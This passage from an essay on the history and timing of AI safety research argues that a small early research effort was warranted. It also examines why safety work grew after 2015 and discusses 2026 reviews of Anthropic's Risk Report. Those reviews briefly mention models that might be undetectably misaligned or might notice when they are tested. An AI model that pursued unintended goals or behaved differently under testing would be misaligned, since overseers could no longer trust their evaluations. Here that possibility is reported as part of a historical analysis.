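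The test is also biased towards the defence. It counts what people chose to study once they had large language models, so most of the papers are about them. And it misses problems that somebody solved early. In 1999, for example, Ng, Harada and Russell settled how to add guiding rewards safely, and no one has needed to prove it again.

So a shortage of systems is a good excuse for much of the research that people didn't do, but not for all of it.

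### The case for a small early effort

Researchers could have seen the central problem without a powerful machine. Wiener's war game had illustrated it by 1960, and by 1998 so had the bicycle program that rode in circles. Russell's calculation about the off switch needs only probability theory, and could have started a research programme in any decade since Wiener wrote.

A safety research programme would have been cheap. The NSF probably spent roughly $62 million on AI in 2014. One per cent of that, $620,000, would have funded about ten graduate students at most, and diverting it would hardly have affected capability research.

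Money alone can't produce experienced researchers quickly, though. Students need supervisors who know the subject, and supervisors need jobs, journals and referees. Someone who had started a doctorate on Weld and Etzioni's open questions in 1995 could have been supervising students by 2005, and some of those students would have been established researchers when deep learning began to advance rapidly. Instead, the donors who arrived in 2015 found few people to fund who had already worked on the problem.

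An obvious objection is that the same reasoning applies to many other remote dangers. If each deserved 1% of a field's money just because 1% is cheap, the field would have little left for anything else. Researchers therefore need some reason to pick one danger over another. In 1965 they had little reason to pick AI. Good had written half a sentence on control and guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978. By 2000 researchers had more to work with than they would for most speculative dangers: a definition of a harmless plan, a running example of a badly chosen reward, a theorem about how to avoid one kind of mistake, and a method for inferring goals from behaviour.

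### When early work is worth most

In July 2014, Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, posted an essay on when people who already wanted to reduce existential risk should do that work. He found reasons both to wait and to hurry.

The reason to wait is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, a problem Ord called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years working on the safety of self-improving AI may learn afterwards that another part of AI mattered more, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers were going to do the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

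Other kinds of work are better done early. It helps to find out early if a group is heading in the wrong direction, which Ord called "course setting". Training and better organisation bring benefits for longer if they come sooner. Recruits can also recruit others, and Ord guessed that an hour spent recruiting in the early days could produce a hundred hours of labour later. He added, with less confidence, that some research has to happen in sequence, like the storeys of a skyscraper, so hiring more people at the end can't make up for a late start. The examples he knew of from business involved lead times of a couple of years at most.

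Growth can make an early start very valuable if the group keeps finding recruits and its work turns out to be useful. As an illustration, a group of ten researchers that grows by 50% a year would have about 577 members after ten years.

| Assumption | Researchers after ten years | Number on useful problems |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 50% every year | 577 | 577 |
| Growth of 50% in the last three years only, once there are systems to study | 34 | 34 |
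| Growth of 12% every year | 31 | 31 |
| Growth of 50%, with nine-tenths of the work wasted | 577 | 58 |
| Growth of 12%, with nine-tenths of the work wasted | 31 | 3 |

In the last case, starting early was pointless, because ten people who began at the end of the decade and chose the right problem would do more than three who started early. That row probably understates the value of starting early, since people who have spent years on the wrong problem can usually move to a better one faster than a newcomer can.

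Spending at the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, grew by roughly 12% a year between 2009 and 2014. Weld and Etzioni's call to arms produced no lasting growth. Safety research grew much faster only once there were systems to study. The number of safety papers at the three big conferences more than doubled every year on average between 2019 and 2025.

Part of the neglect was that nobody would hire people who worked on safety, and a field grows slowly under those conditions. The slow growth before then therefore doesn't show that faster growth was impossible. A few fellowships and a couple of faculty positions in 1996 might have raised the growth rate well above 12%, though I doubt anyone could have sustained 50% for a decade on problems with so few practical uses.

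Uncertainty about when capable machines will arrive is another reason to start early, an argument Ord credits to Owen Cotton-Barratt. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they arrive early, when researchers have done only 100 years of work in total, and a 95% chance that they arrive after 10,000 years of work. One extra year of work adds 1% to the total in the early case and 0.01% in the late case. If the same percentage increase always reduces the risk by the same amount, about 84% of the expected value of that extra year comes from the early case. Someone who thinks the danger is probably far away can still have good reason to work on it now.

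Ord distinguishes specific research from course setting, and the mistake was in course setting. AI researchers had a fair excuse for not building a large programme on controlling highly capable machines before 2012, since much of it would have been wasted, but they had none for failing to check whether the danger was credible. A few people could have done that in a few months, and either answer would have been useful. But Samuel never answered Wiener's war game, and the 2009 panel published no argument for its scepticism.

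The charge that safety got less attention than the evidence justified is therefore weak for the 1960s, when there was little evidence beyond Wiener's article and Good's aside. It is fairly strong from the late 1990s and stronger after 2009, but even then the evidence justified having perhaps ten or twenty people work on safety, not a large share of the field. The charge is weaker for AI safety in the broad sense, because the systems of the time could do only limited harm and researchers did start working on problems like disguised spam once they became a nuisance.

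### What the shift after 2015 shows

If researchers later turned to safety because new evidence about the danger changed their minds, they were in effect admitting that the old priorities were wrong. But they may also have followed money and famous names, or relabeled work they were already doing.

Selman's account supports the first of these explanations, since he thought progress in machine perception had changed his colleagues' minds by 2015. The paper counts fit that explanation less well. Safety papers made up only 0.3% of papers at the main conferences in 2019, seven years after AlexNet, and their share stayed at or below 1% until 2022 while language models improved quickly. The largest rise came between 2023 and 2024. Many papers at a 2024 conference would have been written in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT.

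Chatbots may have led researchers to see loss of control as a real danger. They also gave researchers something to study, and someone could take up red-teaming without believing in the danger. Companies wanted chatbots that followed instructions and didn't embarrass them, so alignment training also improved the product. The order in which topics appeared suggests that having systems to study mattered a lot. Adversarial robustness, which had the longest history, was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on dangerous capabilities, deception and monitoring started from almost nothing.

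Money and endorsement explain the early safety papers better than the later ones. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the dataset tracks. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text had such a link, or 16%. Across all years, Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, or about one in twenty, which is far more than any other charitable funder. These are minimum figures, and a funder can influence people it never pays, for instance by making a subject respectable. Still, most of the growth came from researchers with no visible tie to the people who had promoted the subject.

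Relabelling is harder to measure, because language models classify papers by their abstracts, and authors write abstracts to suit the fashion. Silva tried to screen out token mentions by dropping the 990 of 3,172 candidate safety papers in which safety was only a side note. Of the remaining papers, 37% described no harm in the abstract. Relabelling is most likely in interpretability, since people have many reasons to want to know how a network works. But safeguards for chatbots can't be an old subject under a new name, and relabelling alone is unlikely to explain a rise from nine papers to several hundred.

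Silva also found that only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were about control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. These are the subjects closest to the catastrophes that people cite when they argue for safety research. The count leaves out company reports and blogs, where some of this work appears. But if researchers had turned to safety mainly because they feared losing control of machines, more of them would probably study that risk directly.

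### Critics of the new agenda

Some critics think the field replaced one skewed set of priorities with another. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, whose work Silva draws on, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community" whose members share methods, terminology, some sources of funding and a commitment to preventing catastrophes. This community developed mainly outside universities. Ahmed and colleagues also point out that what counts as a catastrophe depends on who defines it.

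The funding figures partly support this. One foundation supplied more than half of the main grants for reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2024, so a handful of people could decide which problems got funded. The growth of the subject is therefore poor evidence that thousands of researchers had independently judged it important. The problems could still be real, and ordinary grant panels had their own biases, which had helped keep safety research from being funded.

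In a November 2026 study, Silva examined whether research on racial harm had grown along with safety research. Papers focused on race rose fourfold, from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, while safety papers rose 38-fold. Race stayed at 5% to 7% of ethics research throughout. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Several papers had found that filters for toxic language, a safety measure, harm people who speak African American English, but presented this finding as ethics research.

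Some of this follows from Silva's definitions, which put most work on social bias under ethics. Silva acknowledged this and added checks that don't depend on the categories. One was whether an abstract describes racial harm in safety vocabulary, and only 3 of 254 did.

The comparison counts against the idea that evidence of harm drove the growth of safety research. Researchers had already documented racial harm in working systems, including face analysis that made more errors on some groups and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra help. Loss of control was still largely a prediction. If documented harm decided what the field studied, research on race should have grown at least as fast as safety research. But ethics started from a much higher base, with 318 papers in 2020 against 34 for safety, so some of its growth had presumably happened before the count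 began.

A stronger complaint, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, is that safety took resources away from ethics, because worry about unlikely disasters uses up talent, money and attention that could go to people whom AI is harming now. Silva's figures give this limited support. The number of ethics papers almost quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers didn't fall, but at the mainstream machine learning and language conferences it fell to 4.2% in 2025. Nobody can tell from these counts how much ethics research there would have been without the boom in safety. Roytburg and Miller also found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp or the other, so few people were in a position to move between them.

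If the distraction argument is right, it also applies to the years before 2015. A critic could say that any money for safety in 1995 would have been better spent on privacy or discrimination. But the main conferences were publishing almost nothing on those subjects either, so a small safety group would have competed for money mostly with capability research.

### What 2026 adds

Events in 2026 give some idea of how much the lost time mattered, though they can't show what a researcher should have expected in 1995.

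In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the AI company Anthropic assessed the danger that its models might be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It argued that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model was "very unlikely", but thought that if such misalignment did exist, a catastrophe was only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It listed as a limitation that models might notice tests more often than it believed, which would add to Yudkowsky's old doubts about testing.

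The evaluation group METR reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

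Eleven years after the open letter, with far more money and with real systems to examine, a leading company's models were still safe in large part because their abilities were limited. The 2009 panel had found slow progress reassuring for a similar reason. This suggests that the problem takes a long time to solve, which strengthens the case for having started earlier. It also makes it less likely that ten or twenty people in the 1990s would have solved the problem. They might have saved later researchers a few years, but it is hard to say more than that.

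A second review concerned machines that do AI research, the premise of Good's intelligence explosion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anyone who planned to begin safety work when capable machines were close would have needed to know when they were close. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In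 a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers predicted when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, and their median answer was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he had a stake in the result, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow. The research group Epoch AI found that forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. The median forecast for a test of very hard mathematics was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. For a test of computer hacking skills, forecasters expected 62%, but the result was 82%. People can apparently predict some benchmark scores a year ahead, but they do much worse with breakthroughs.

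Forecasters have also expected progress too soon. Simon and Newell did so in 1957, and Good predicted an intelligence explosion by a date that passed without one. The mistakes of 2025 and 2026 are therefore a reason not to rely on any date, including a distant one, rather than evidence that AI researchers should always have expected rapid progress. They also favour Cotton-Barratt's hedge of having a small group keep working on the problem while everyone else is unsure how long there is.
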